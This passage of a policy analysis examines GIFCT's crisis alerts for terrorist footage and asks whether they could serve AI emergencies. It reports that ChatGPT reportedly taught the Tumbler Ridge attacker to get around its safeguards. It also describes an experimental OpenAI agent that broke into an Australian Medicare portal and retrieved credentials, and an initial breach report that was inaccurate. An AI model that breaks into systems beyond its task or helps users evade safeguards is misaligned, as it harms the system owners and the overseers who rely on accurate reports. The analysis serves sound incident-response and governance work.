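GIFCT nearly closed its budget gap in 2024 by cutting spending. Much of the saving apparently came from grants to other organisations, which fell by about half, to $489,000. GIFCT ended the year with $4.9 million in assets, enough to cover about 18 months of spending at the 2025 rate.

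GIFCT spends little of its budget directly on alerts. In 2025 it spent $215,588 on incident response and the hash-sharing database together, about 7 percent of the total. It spent $391,669 on its academic research network and $1,226,367 on support for members. Some of the staff time behind an alert may be counted in other categories, so 7 percent could understate the cost. Still, that amount wouldn't pay for many night shifts, and the number of alerts has since doubled.

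GIFCT's 2025 report describes the Board as providing the operating budget, so GIFCT relies for money on the companies it would have to criticise for a poor response. Compulsory dues could weaken that dependence if they bring in a large share of the income, but without a breakdown by company, outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

### X leaves

X, which co-founded GIFCT under its former name, Twitter, ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety work, meaning moderation and enforcement. GIFCT also said it looked forward to working with X at events and in wider initiatives.

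WIRED had described conflict within GIFCT in *Inside Two Years of Turmoil at Big Tech's Anti-Terrorism Group* (2024). The two accounts could both be true, since a company may prefer to do its own moderation and also want to leave a troubled forum. X left in the year dues became compulsory, but GIFCT didn't mention money in its explanation.

X's departure from GIFCT weakens the alert system for both X and the remaining members. Suppose an attacker's video appears first on X, and X's moderators find it within ten minutes. When X was a member, they could have shared a hash of the video with the other companies once GIFCT had activated an alert. Now those companies have to wait until someone finds a copy elsewhere or GIFCT's staff create a hash from a public post. X can also no longer use hashes from YouTube or Meta to recognise new versions of the video.

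X loses more than the member companies do, because it loses signals from more than 40 companies while they lose only X's. But people look for news on X in the first minutes after an attack, so its moderators may see footage before most others do. People can also repost copies that stay up on X to members' services, as happened with copies on file-sharing sites after the Buffalo attack.

GIFCT couldn't have stopped X, one of its founders, from leaving. A voluntary system has no penalty for leaving, and a company that leaves still benefits when other services remove copies that its own users would have linked to. If several large companies reasoned the same way, each departure would make membership less valuable to those that remained. That hasn't happened so far. In the year X left, seven companies joined, GIFCT's income rose, and GIFCT put its members' combined audience at more than 5 billion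 people a month. GIFCT seems able to survive one departure, but losing Meta or YouTube would be more serious because each has a seat on the Board as well as a very large service.

### The "content cartel" argument

GIFCT's growth strengthens the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's objection to "content cartels", her term in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) for arrangements in which platforms cooperate to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Douek argues that a platform's power over speech is normally limited because people can go elsewhere. If one company bans a video by mistake, its owner can post it on another service, and the public can compare how the two services behave. When companies share a list, other services can repeat the mistake.

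The largest companies also have the most influence over a shared list because they have the staff to find and hash content. A small company may have nobody who can review a match in Arabic or Tagalog, so it may remove whatever matches. The large company's judgement then applies on both services. Douek objected to cooperation that nobody can hold to account, and which might look more legitimate than one company's decision only because several companies took part. She didn't conclude that companies should stop cooperating. Terrorists use several services at once, and small companies need the help.

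GIFCT's main answer is that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. The elected Board seats are also a partial answer because they give smaller companies some influence, as are the membership criteria, which require every member to hear appeals. At the end of 2025, only about half the members had connected to the database or were connecting to it, so the list is still some way from governing the whole internet.

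GIFCT could test whether its members decide independently. Suppose that five companies each review matches to the same 1,000 items. If they all remove the same 990, either the list is very accurate or the smaller companies are following the larger ones, and someone would have to check a sample of the 990 to find out which. If some companies keep 200 items that others remove, that would show they decide independently. GIFCT publishes no such figures, so the core of Douek's criticism stands.

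A user who objects to a shared hash has no obvious place to complain. GIFCT directs questions about specific content to its member companies, so if three services block a photographer's video, the photographer must appeal to each one, probably without learning that the same hash caused all three decisions.

### Pressure from governments

Governments could use such a list to avoid their own courts. To ban a video by law, officials normally need a statute and a written decision that someone can challenge, but they can make a suggestion to a company without either. Companies that expect new regulation have a reason to agree. If one of them then adds the video's hash to the list, other companies may remove the video without knowing that a government was involved.

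In July 2020, the digital rights groups Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raised this danger in a joint letter with other organisations to GIFCT's first executive director. They were especially worried that governments had seats on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee.

GIFCT keeps governments out of the database. It put them in the minority on the committee, required a non-governmental chair, and admitted only governments that belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to support human rights online. In August 2026 the committee's list had ten civil society members, two intergovernmental bodies and six governments (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand).

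These rules are a reasonable protection against the crudest interference, because a repressive government couldn't get a seat and no government could add a hash. But an official could still ask a member company to add one. GIFCT's annual report describes no label for entries prompted by a government, though one would be easy to add. Given how many referrals EU authorities send to companies, the number of hashes that began with a government request might not be small.

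GIFCT has also moved closer to governments in other ways. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum with the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate that provides for close technical cooperation. Officials made up 23 percent of the 178 people in its working groups that year. A body that has to telephone governments during attacks can hardly avoid such cooperation, and there is no public evidence that any government has used it to get lawful speech removed. But the critics argued that outsiders couldn't tell if one had, and GIFCT hasn't answered that criticism.

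### A database that outsiders can't inspect

Svea Windwehr and Jillian York of EFF argued in *One Database to Rule Them All* (2020) that secrecy prevents researchers from checking whether the hashed items are really terrorist content. An error could last for years because only those who made it and those who rely on it can see it.

GIFCT has since become more open. It publishes an annual breakdown of the labels and the rules for adding a hash, and members must follow a code of conduct when they use the database. Members must also publish transparency reports, but GIFCT asks only for takedown numbers "in general". A company can meet that requirement with one total covering spam, nudity and terrorism, which can't show what effect the shared hashes had.

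Debriefs give outsiders a better view of particular cases. GIFCT holds one with governments and civil society groups whenever it activates a PCI, its alert for attackers' footage. It hasn't committed to doing so for its other two types of alert, which made up most of the alerts in 2026. Those carry less risk of wrongful removal, but one of them, the DFI, concerns a person's accounts and activity on several services. Privacy advocates would have at least as many questions about a DFI as about a video.

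One good reason not to publish the database is that anyone with the hashes could test edited copies of a video until one no longer matched. An independent audit would avoid that problem, but auditors would need to see the original content along with the hashes, before companies delete it.

The audit could be small. If about 5 percent of the items were wrongly included, a random sample of 400 would usually estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. The sample would have to come from items whose originals still exist, so the result might not hold for old entries. Even so, a few reviewers could finish the work in weeks, and the public would learn more about accuracy from it than from members' occasional feedback. The demand for outside inspection is the clearest criticism that GIFCT has left unanswered.

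### Who bears the errors

Mistakes in the database probably affect some groups more than others. Its early material came from Islamist groups, so a wrongly included item or misread news clip was likely to concern Muslims and often to be in Arabic. For this reason, BSR's 2021 assessment treated the counterterrorism field's focus on Islamist extremism as a human rights risk. People outside Western countries face a further problem because companies tend to have fewer moderators who know their languages and politics.

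GIFCT later included more far-right material, which makes the database less one-sided but doesn't necessarily protect the people already at risk. If 1,000 wrongful removals all affected Muslims, and wider rules added 1,000 that affected other people, the Muslim share would fall from 100 to 50 percent, but just as many Muslims would lose their posts.

Other measures deal more directly with the causes of error. In 2025 GIFCT helped members translate extremist slogans and slurs, which a moderator who doesn't know the language could easily misread. It held a workshop in Malta on terrorism in West Africa, with participants from Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal and other countries. GIFCT and BSR also trained members to apply human rights standards to takedowns, and five companies received individual reviews.

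GIFCT adopted a human rights policy after the assessment and issued a new one in May 2026. The earlier policy accepted that states' duties and companies' responsibilities are both relevant to GIFCT's work, because governments and companies both take part in its programmes. Critics can hold GIFCT to that statement. From 2026, GIFCT's own staff are taking over the human rights reviews of new members that BSR used to help with. They may know the companies better than a consultant would, but they may be less independent because they work for an organisation that wants to grow.

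None of these steps shows whether errors have become less common or more evenly spread. GIFCT's annual report has no figures on wrongful matches by language, country or religion. Religion would be difficult to record, and companies shouldn't guess it. Language and country are much easier to record, and members could start with the appeals that users have won.

### From advisory committee to advisory council

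The Independent Advisory Committee was the closest thing GIFCT had to an outside check. GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025) told applicants that the committee's job was to advise the Board and report annually on GIFCT's priorities and past performance. The Board published a response to at least one of these reports.

The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee could advise but not compel. Under its interim terms of reference (GIFCT, 2021), it relied on GIFCT for administrative support, and the Board reviewed its composition. In one of its annual reports, the committee described its advice as tangible and its engagement with the Board as gaining momentum. It also asked to be consulted early about the dates, location and agenda of GIFCT's summit, which suggests that it had little influence over how companies handle footage.

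The committee's independence from the industry also had limits. Jonathan Russell, who became chair in October 2025, works for Violence Prevention Network, a civil society organisation, but previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta (GIFCT, 2025). Someone with that background can ask better questions than most outsiders, but such appointments also make critics doubt whether a committee will press its strongest criticisms of the companies.

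GIFCT used "civil society" broadly, to include foundations, researchers and technical experts. Civil society made up 39 percent of participants in its 2025 working groups, slightly more than the companies. Practitioners accounted for 20 percentage points of that and academics for 14, so 5 percent of all participants, or about nine people, came from advocacy groups. Organisations like Access Now and EFF could therefore be almost absent even though civil society was the largest group.

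On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced an Independent Advisory Council to replace the committee. It described the change as a move to a more flexible, integrated and expertise-driven model. Flexibility could help during an attack in Malaysia, for example, if GIFCT could bring in people who know the country instead of relying on a fixed list of members. It could also make criticism easier to avoid, because a council whose members change may find it harder to follow up on advice the Board has ignored.

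The council would need to match the old committee's civil society majority, non-governmental chair and regular published assessment of GIFCT's work. To go further, it would need access to a sample of the database and to the times when the Board received and decided each request for an alert.

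## How do AI companies share emergency alerts today?

GIFCT's alerts reach at least one specialist AI developer, Anthropic, but they concern attacks by people. For dangers from AI systems themselves, six large companies have agreed to share information with one another, and developers must report some incidents to authorities in the EU and California. No public arrangement appears to alert rival AI companies and several governments together within hours.

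### AI companies in GIFCT

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined GIFCT in 2025. At the end of that year, GIFCT counted five members that offered AI services. It didn't name them, but they probably included some of the large technology companies that had joined because of their social networks or video sites. None of GIFCT's news headlines from late April to mid-September 2026 are about an AI developer joining.

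It is unclear whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a member of GIFCT. Heath (2026) wrote in *Closing the Gap* in August that nearly all AI labs or their parent companies had joined, but he didn't list them. He tests models for both OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, so he may know more than is public. GIFCT's (2025) list of participants in its 2025 working groups includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI isn't a member, because a company can be a member without joining a working group.

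### What an AI company can do with an alert

AI companies may hold evidence about an attack. According to the report by GIFCT's AI working group, attackers in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala reportedly used AI to plan their attacks or develop ideas for them. GIFCT issued alerts for three of these attacks, and the Las Vegas attack doesn't appear in its log.

A chatbot company needs different information from an alert than a video site does. An attacker's footage spreads on services where people post to an audience, while most chatbot conversations are private. The chatbot company may therefore have little to remove, but it may have records of what the attacker asked in the months before the attack.

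GIFCT starts a DFI when an attacker has a large online presence but there is no footage. If members learn the usernames he used elsewhere, an AI company could search for a matching account, preserve the conversations and contact the police. If privacy law allows, it could also tell other members which services the attacker had mentioned. GIFCT uses an IA for unclear events, so the company might have only a place and a few confirmed facts. Those could still help it stop its chatbot from repeating a false rumour about the attacker's identity.

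A PCI, the alert for attacker-made footage, matters most to companies whose tools edit images or video. Someone might upload a clip and ask for an animated version that other companies' filters would miss. An AI company with access to the shared hashes could recognise the clip and refuse the request, but Anthropic wasn't on GIFCT's list of database users at the end of 2025.

Hashes are much less useful for text that a chatbot writes. If two people ask a chatbot for a speech praising an attack, they will normally get different texts, and the hash of one won't match the other. Heath criticises the database for covering pieces of content but not the signs that someone is misusing a model. Such signs could include a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

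GIFCT plans to share more than hashes. The working group's December 2025 report described a near-term goal of creating a "knowledge hub" where members could follow trends, test scenarios together and share threat indicators, with data organised by GIFCT's alert types. Members already had a portal, Compass, with briefings and a wiki about past attacks and attackers, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

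The planned exchange is difficult because early signs of misuse often look harmless. The working group noted that a jailbreak attempt may seem benign on its own, and most people who try one aren't planning violence. A company that shared every attempt would send its competitors many irrelevant reports and information about innocent users, but one that waited until the danger was obvious might warn them too late.

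Eight months after the working group's report, Heath was still proposing a dedicated channel for intelligence about terrorists' use of AI. It would collect reports from AI companies, platforms and governments, check them, and send the results to those who need them. He thinks GIFCT could host it. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed an AI threat fusion center because the relevant information is scattered across intelligence agencies, companies and researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*. War on the Rocks published a similar argument for new structures to share government intelligence with AI developers. These proposals suggest that people who work on the problem consider the existing channels patchy.

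### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

At about 1:20 p.m. on 10 February 2026, police received a report of an active shooter at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. They issued a public alert and cancelled it at 5:45 p.m., when they no longer believed anyone was in danger, according to the RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026). The attacker had killed eight people and then herself.

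GIFCT's log has an IA for Tumbler Ridge dated 11 February. The entry gives no time and doesn't mention what members shared.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, and employees debated whether to refer the case to Canadian police, according to Owen and Hayes (2026) in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. OpenAI banned the account that month, about eight months before the attack. It told the police about the messages only after the attack, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

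A GIFCT alert couldn't have filled that gap, because all three types respond to an attack or other violent event, and in June 2025 there had been none. Even if OpenAI had been a member, it would have had to raise its concerns informally or go directly to the police.

It is also hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act on the messages and would have had to follow the case for months. But a referral would at least have let them combine the messages with anything else they knew about her, whereas OpenAI's ban ended her use of one account and gave the police no information.

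There is a reasonable case for a high referral threshold. In an invented example, a company's software flags 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and five of them would go on to attack someone. If the company referred everyone, the police would receive the names of 9,995 people who would not attack anyone, including novelists and people in distress. If it referred only the 100 most alarming cases, officers could look at each one properly, but some of the five might not be among them. Outsiders could judge a real threshold only if the company published how many accounts it flags and how many it refers.

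### What changed in Canada

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa in February. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said officials had expressed disappointment and that the company had offered no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). He also confirmed that OpenAI was cooperating with the police. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly.

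In a letter replying to Solomon later that month, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards over the previous several months and changed its protocol for referring violent cases to the police. It had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its test for an "imminent and credible risk", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI said that under the new protocol, it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the same messages today.

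According to The Logic, the letter also promised points of contact with Canadian police so that OpenAI could quickly pass on information when there was a risk of real-world violence. Ardern's office had no such contacts with the companies in March 2019. But this arrangement connects only OpenAI and Canadian police, and it doesn't alert another AI company whose chatbot the same person might use next.

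In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review again every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to report it to the police. This could identify other people who had fallen below the old threshold. But the company would also re-examine a year of private conversations because of one terrible case, and the effect on privacy would depend on how many it shared with the police.

As well as referring users to the police, AI companies could offer them help. A contractor that provides crisis support for OpenAI and Anthropic is developing a tool in New Zealand that would direct people who show violent extremist tendencies on ChatGPT to human and chatbot support, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). This could suit someone who is drifting towards violence but has no plan, because the police might have no grounds to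 approach them.

Most of the changes in Canada have been to OpenAI's own policy. The government reconvened an expert panel on online harms, and McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes urged ministers to include chatbots in a revised online harms law. No new Canadian duty to report such conversations appears to have taken effect by the end of October 2026.

Relations with British Columbia got worse on 21 September, when the province announced that it had sued OpenAI in California. Niki Sharma, its attorney general, said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist then published some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The federal government said the report raised "serious questions"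 (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

If the journalist is right, the attack also exposed a fault in the product, and other AI developers could have used the details to test whether their own models would give the same advice. Instead, much of the dispute over the details has moved to the courts. In late October OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company facing a large lawsuit has an incentive to say as little as possible, even to people who want the information for safety work.

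### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have a separate body for dangers in their own technology, the Frontier Model Forum. It is an industry non-profit for companies that build or deploy the most advanced AI models. In mid-2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them also belong to GIFCT, so their staff already have some experience with a shared alert system.

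In 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak that works on several of them, and attempts to misuse or break into AI systems. It also covers "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Suppose one member finds a way of wording questions that makes its model explain how to make a dangerous virus. That company could warn the other five, and each could test and fix its own model before the method became widely known. The companies wouldn't need to involve any government or publish the method.

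Alerts go to the other members. The public description of the agreement includes no deadline and no requirement to notify a government. There is no public log like GIFCT's, so outsiders can't tell how often members have used the agreement or how quickly they responded. A developer outside the Forum, including any in China, has no right to a warning even if its model has the same weakness. The Forum admits only companies with a proven ability to build or deploy frontier models and a commitment to safety. This restriction probably makes members more willing to share, but it leaves out smaller companies that may need the warnings more.

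### Reporting duties in the EU and California

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office could pass on what it learns, but the Act doesn't create an automatic warning to other developers or to countries outside the EU, so they can't count on hearing in time. Heath notes that the code doesn't list terrorism as a separate risk, although it covers related ones such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

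California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office may share reports with the federal government and other parts of the state government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary. The law doesn't require anyone to alert competing companies or foreign governments.

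The following table compares these channels with a GIFCT alert.

| Channel | Who receives the information | Time limit | Other companies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT alert | All members | None, but staff alert members once it is active | GIFCT members | Relevant governments, for a PCI |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum's members | None published | The Forum's members | No published rule |
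| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | No automatic warning | No automatic warning outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No automatic warning | No automatic warning |

Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. California's wasn't yet in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on stolen or altered models, loss of control and catastrophes. One threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU's reporting duty applies to incidents that have already led to serious harm. Both laws are mainly designed to help authorities understand failures and supervise developers. Fifteen days may be adequate for that, but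 it is far too slow if the same fault is about to cause harm through another company's model.

The lack of a duty to tell other countries has already had consequences. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September.

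### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI issued a coordinated warning, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public.

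The companies didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

On 2 December, before the statement appeared, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat. It distinguished the discovery from work on a different kind of cryptography, which Anthropic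 had published on 30 November.

So the companies seem to have warned the US government, which then warned the UK government. That gave the US government considerable control over which other countries heard early. There is no public list of the governments it briefed, and those it didn't brief may have learned of the problem from the joint statement, at the same time as any criminals who read it.

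Such caution is reasonable because a detailed alert would have shown attackers where to look. Replacing cryptography also takes months or years, so a few days' delay in telling a foreign government may have done little harm. But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with a similarly capable model could too, and it might not report them.

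The case is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI can agree on a public message and inform a government before they publish. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in an emergency, because they had time to choose their words and nobody had to stop an attack in progress. It also isn't clear whether they used the Frontier Model Forum or contacted each other directly. It isn't public when each company made its discovery, told the US government and learned of the other's findings, so we can't calculate how long Britain waited.

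## Which parts of the model would work for an AI emergency?

The contact directory, the debriefs and the exercises could work in an AI emergency with few changes. The triggers and the closing rule would need rewriting, and hashes would be much less useful than they are for footage. The hardest problem is that the company that has to raise the alarm may also have caused the harm, which the terrorist-content protocols never had to deal with. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026, when it found that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government health portal almost two months earlier.

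### The case for borrowing

In a 2023 Washington Post article, *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, Ardern offered the Christchurch Call as a model for governing AI. She argued that existing institutions couldn't deal with the problem she faced in 2019, whereas a new coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups came together within two months. Its leaders then met every year to choose priorities, so the agenda could change with the technology.

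That argument supports a type of coalition more than an alert system, and her evidence about alerts is weaker than it looks. She said the crisis protocols enabled companies to stop the Buffalo livestream within two minutes, but Twitch ended that stream about two hours before GIFCT's alert began. The protocols may still have made Twitch better prepared in general.

Research on other crises provides a better reason to borrow from the terrorist-content protocols. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. It concluded that governments respond best when they can use institutions, experts and monitoring that already exist. It recommends that AI companies open emergency channels to governments and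 build similar channels into existing industry bodies, that governments define in advance the conditions that activate their emergency powers, and that everyone rehearse the response.

A footnote in the Chatham House paper lists GIFCT and the Christchurch Call as examples of loose coalitions on which companies could base a crisis protocol. The paper's case studies come from finance, cybersecurity and public health, so they leave out the experience with terrorist-content alerts since 2019.

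*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes its structure from China's disaster law instead of the terrorism protocols. That law divides an emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The paper concentrates on the first two phases and recommends that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. It compares these commitments to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. GIFCT's alerts are closer to fire escapes. A country can have both, but an alert helps only after prevention has failed.

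The case for borrowing rests mainly on better communication, since nobody has independently measured how much GIFCT's alerts reduce the spread of footage.

### Eight features and three emergencies

Suppose a group asks one company's chatbot how a water plant's control software works, has a second company's chatbot write code, and uses a third company's to draft emails that trick staff into revealing their passwords. Each company sees only one odd request, so none of them sees the whole plan.

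In a different kind of emergency, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into computer systems in another country. Thieves could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards.

The answers in the table are inferences from how each feature has worked for attackers' footage.

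| Feature | Misuse of several companies' models | Agent breaks into systems abroad | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed trigger** | Partly: each sign may look harmless | Yes: unauthorised access is a fairly clear test | Yes, once the developer confirms the theft |
| **Standing contact list** | Yes | Yes, if it includes national cyber agencies | Yes, if it includes hosting and cloud companies |
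| **Neutral hub** | Yes: it can combine reports from rivals | Partly: the developer can warn the victim directly | Partly: few people should know at first |
| **Shareable fingerprint** | Partly: account details, with privacy risks | Partly: traces of the method, which others could copy | Partly: a hash finds only unaltered copies |
| **Separate decisions by each company** | Yes, unless the group can move to a company that does nothing | No: the developer has to stop its own agent | Partly: one careless host is enough |
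| **Notice to the affected government** | Partly: the target may be unknown | Yes | Partly: every country may be affected |
| **Closing rule** | Partly: the group may only have gone quiet | Yes: when the operator has fixed the system and both sides have checked for further access | No: nobody can recall the copies |
| **Debrief and exercises** | Yes | Yes, with someone other than the developer in charge | Yes, in confidence |

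The hub would help most in the misuse case. A single moderator can recognise an attacker's video because it is alarming by itself, but the requests about the water plant become alarming only when someone puts them together. Rival companies are unlikely to show one another their users' conversations, but a hub could compare limited details from all three companies, such as payment accounts, and ask for more only if they match.

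Triggers are harder to write for an AI emergency because its first sign could resemble an ordinary software failure, whereas GIFCT's staff could check the old conditions largely by looking at the footage and reading the news. The best part of GIFCT's model to copy for this purpose is the Incident Advisory (IA), its provisional alert for unclear events. Zhang and colleagues describe another useful starting point, a Chinese guide from September 2025 that sorts incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. If countries kept their own scales but agreed which level required notifying the others, they wouldn't have to negotiate a single definition of an emergency.

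Misuse of an AI model often leaves companies with nothing like a video hash to share. To test whether its own chatbot has the same weakness as a rival's, a company may need the exact wording that got round the rival's safeguards, which an attacker would also want. Stolen weights suit hashing better because they are files. But an exact hash changes if the thief alters one number, and a thief who runs the model on private computers never uploads it anywhere a company could check.

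Letting each company decide for itself works less well when a single holdout can defeat everyone else's effort. A host that left stolen model weights online would keep them available, as small services did with copies of the Buffalo footage. Even after the host removed the file, the copies people had downloaded would remain in use.

GIFCT's practice of closing an alert after about a day also wouldn't suit stolen weights. The emergency team could stand down, but someone would have to spend months or years watching for use of the model. An alert about an agent's break-in is easier to close, because the owner of the breached system can confirm that it has fixed the weakness and replaced its passwords.

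### The Medicare breach

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked a model during internal training and testing in June 2026 to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had difficulty finding the figures. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

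The model was experimental, and OpenAI ran it without all the safeguards of its public products. The company also found activity affecting the websites of three other Australian public bodies.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds the contacts on 15 and 22 September, which it takes from The Guardian. Dates are in Australian time.

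| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts to check whether the weakness is real | 87 |
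| 15 September | It confirms the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling Australia. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government.

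A protocol modeled on those for terrorist content would have done almost nothing to shorten the first 54 days. The break-in produced no news reports or public posts that could have alerted a hub. OpenAI found it only because a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, led the company to review its earlier training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Better monitoring of the agent or the portal could have shortened this period.

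An agreed trigger with a deadline could have prevented most of the 29-day delay. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". If a rule had required a first message within 24 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks before the email.

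However, the trigger would have needed legal force, or at least a firm commitment. Only OpenAI knew about the breach, so no rival or hub could have started the alert, and a purely voluntary system would have left OpenAI free to keep investigating without sending one. A vote like the one GIFCT's Board takes would only have added a step, so an AI company should be able to send the first alert about its own incident without anyone else's approval. California's and New York's reporting laws wouldn't have ensured that Australia heard about the breach, because they direct reports to state authorities.

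OpenAI's email of 10 September was both late and inaccurate. It said the company's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let people or software into a system. OpenAI later said the model had retrieved some. Services Australia needed to know that as soon as possible, because replacing stolen credentials is a basic part of the repair. It would have been safer to send a quick first message and correct it later, just as GIFCT sends updates during an alert.

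A contact list would have helped most with the last nine days. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to verify it the following Monday. A message to a shared emergency mailbox at the Australian Signals Directorate could have reached the responsible people on the first day. Services Australia would still have needed time to check the weakness, but other agencies could have known about the report in the meantime.

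High-level access does not replace such a list. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that September. The government still learned of the breach through the public inbox.

The other features would have saved Australia little or no time. There was no file to hash, and other companies had no decision to make about the portal. A hub might have been more useful to everyone else. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a known intermediary could have helped them recognise the messages as genuine. The hub could also have prompted other developers to search their records. Anthropic, whose agents have broken into other organisations' websites, told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

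An exercise before the breach could have found the weak point. One test email on a Thursday night would have shown how long a warning took to reach the prime minister's office.

With a 24-hour rule and a working contact list, Australia could have learned of the breach on about 13 August, still 55 days after it happened but 28 days before the email and 37 days before the prime minister's office heard. The delay apparently caused little harm this time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the weakness seems to have stayed open until September, and a criminal could have found it too.

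### When the company is the source of the harm

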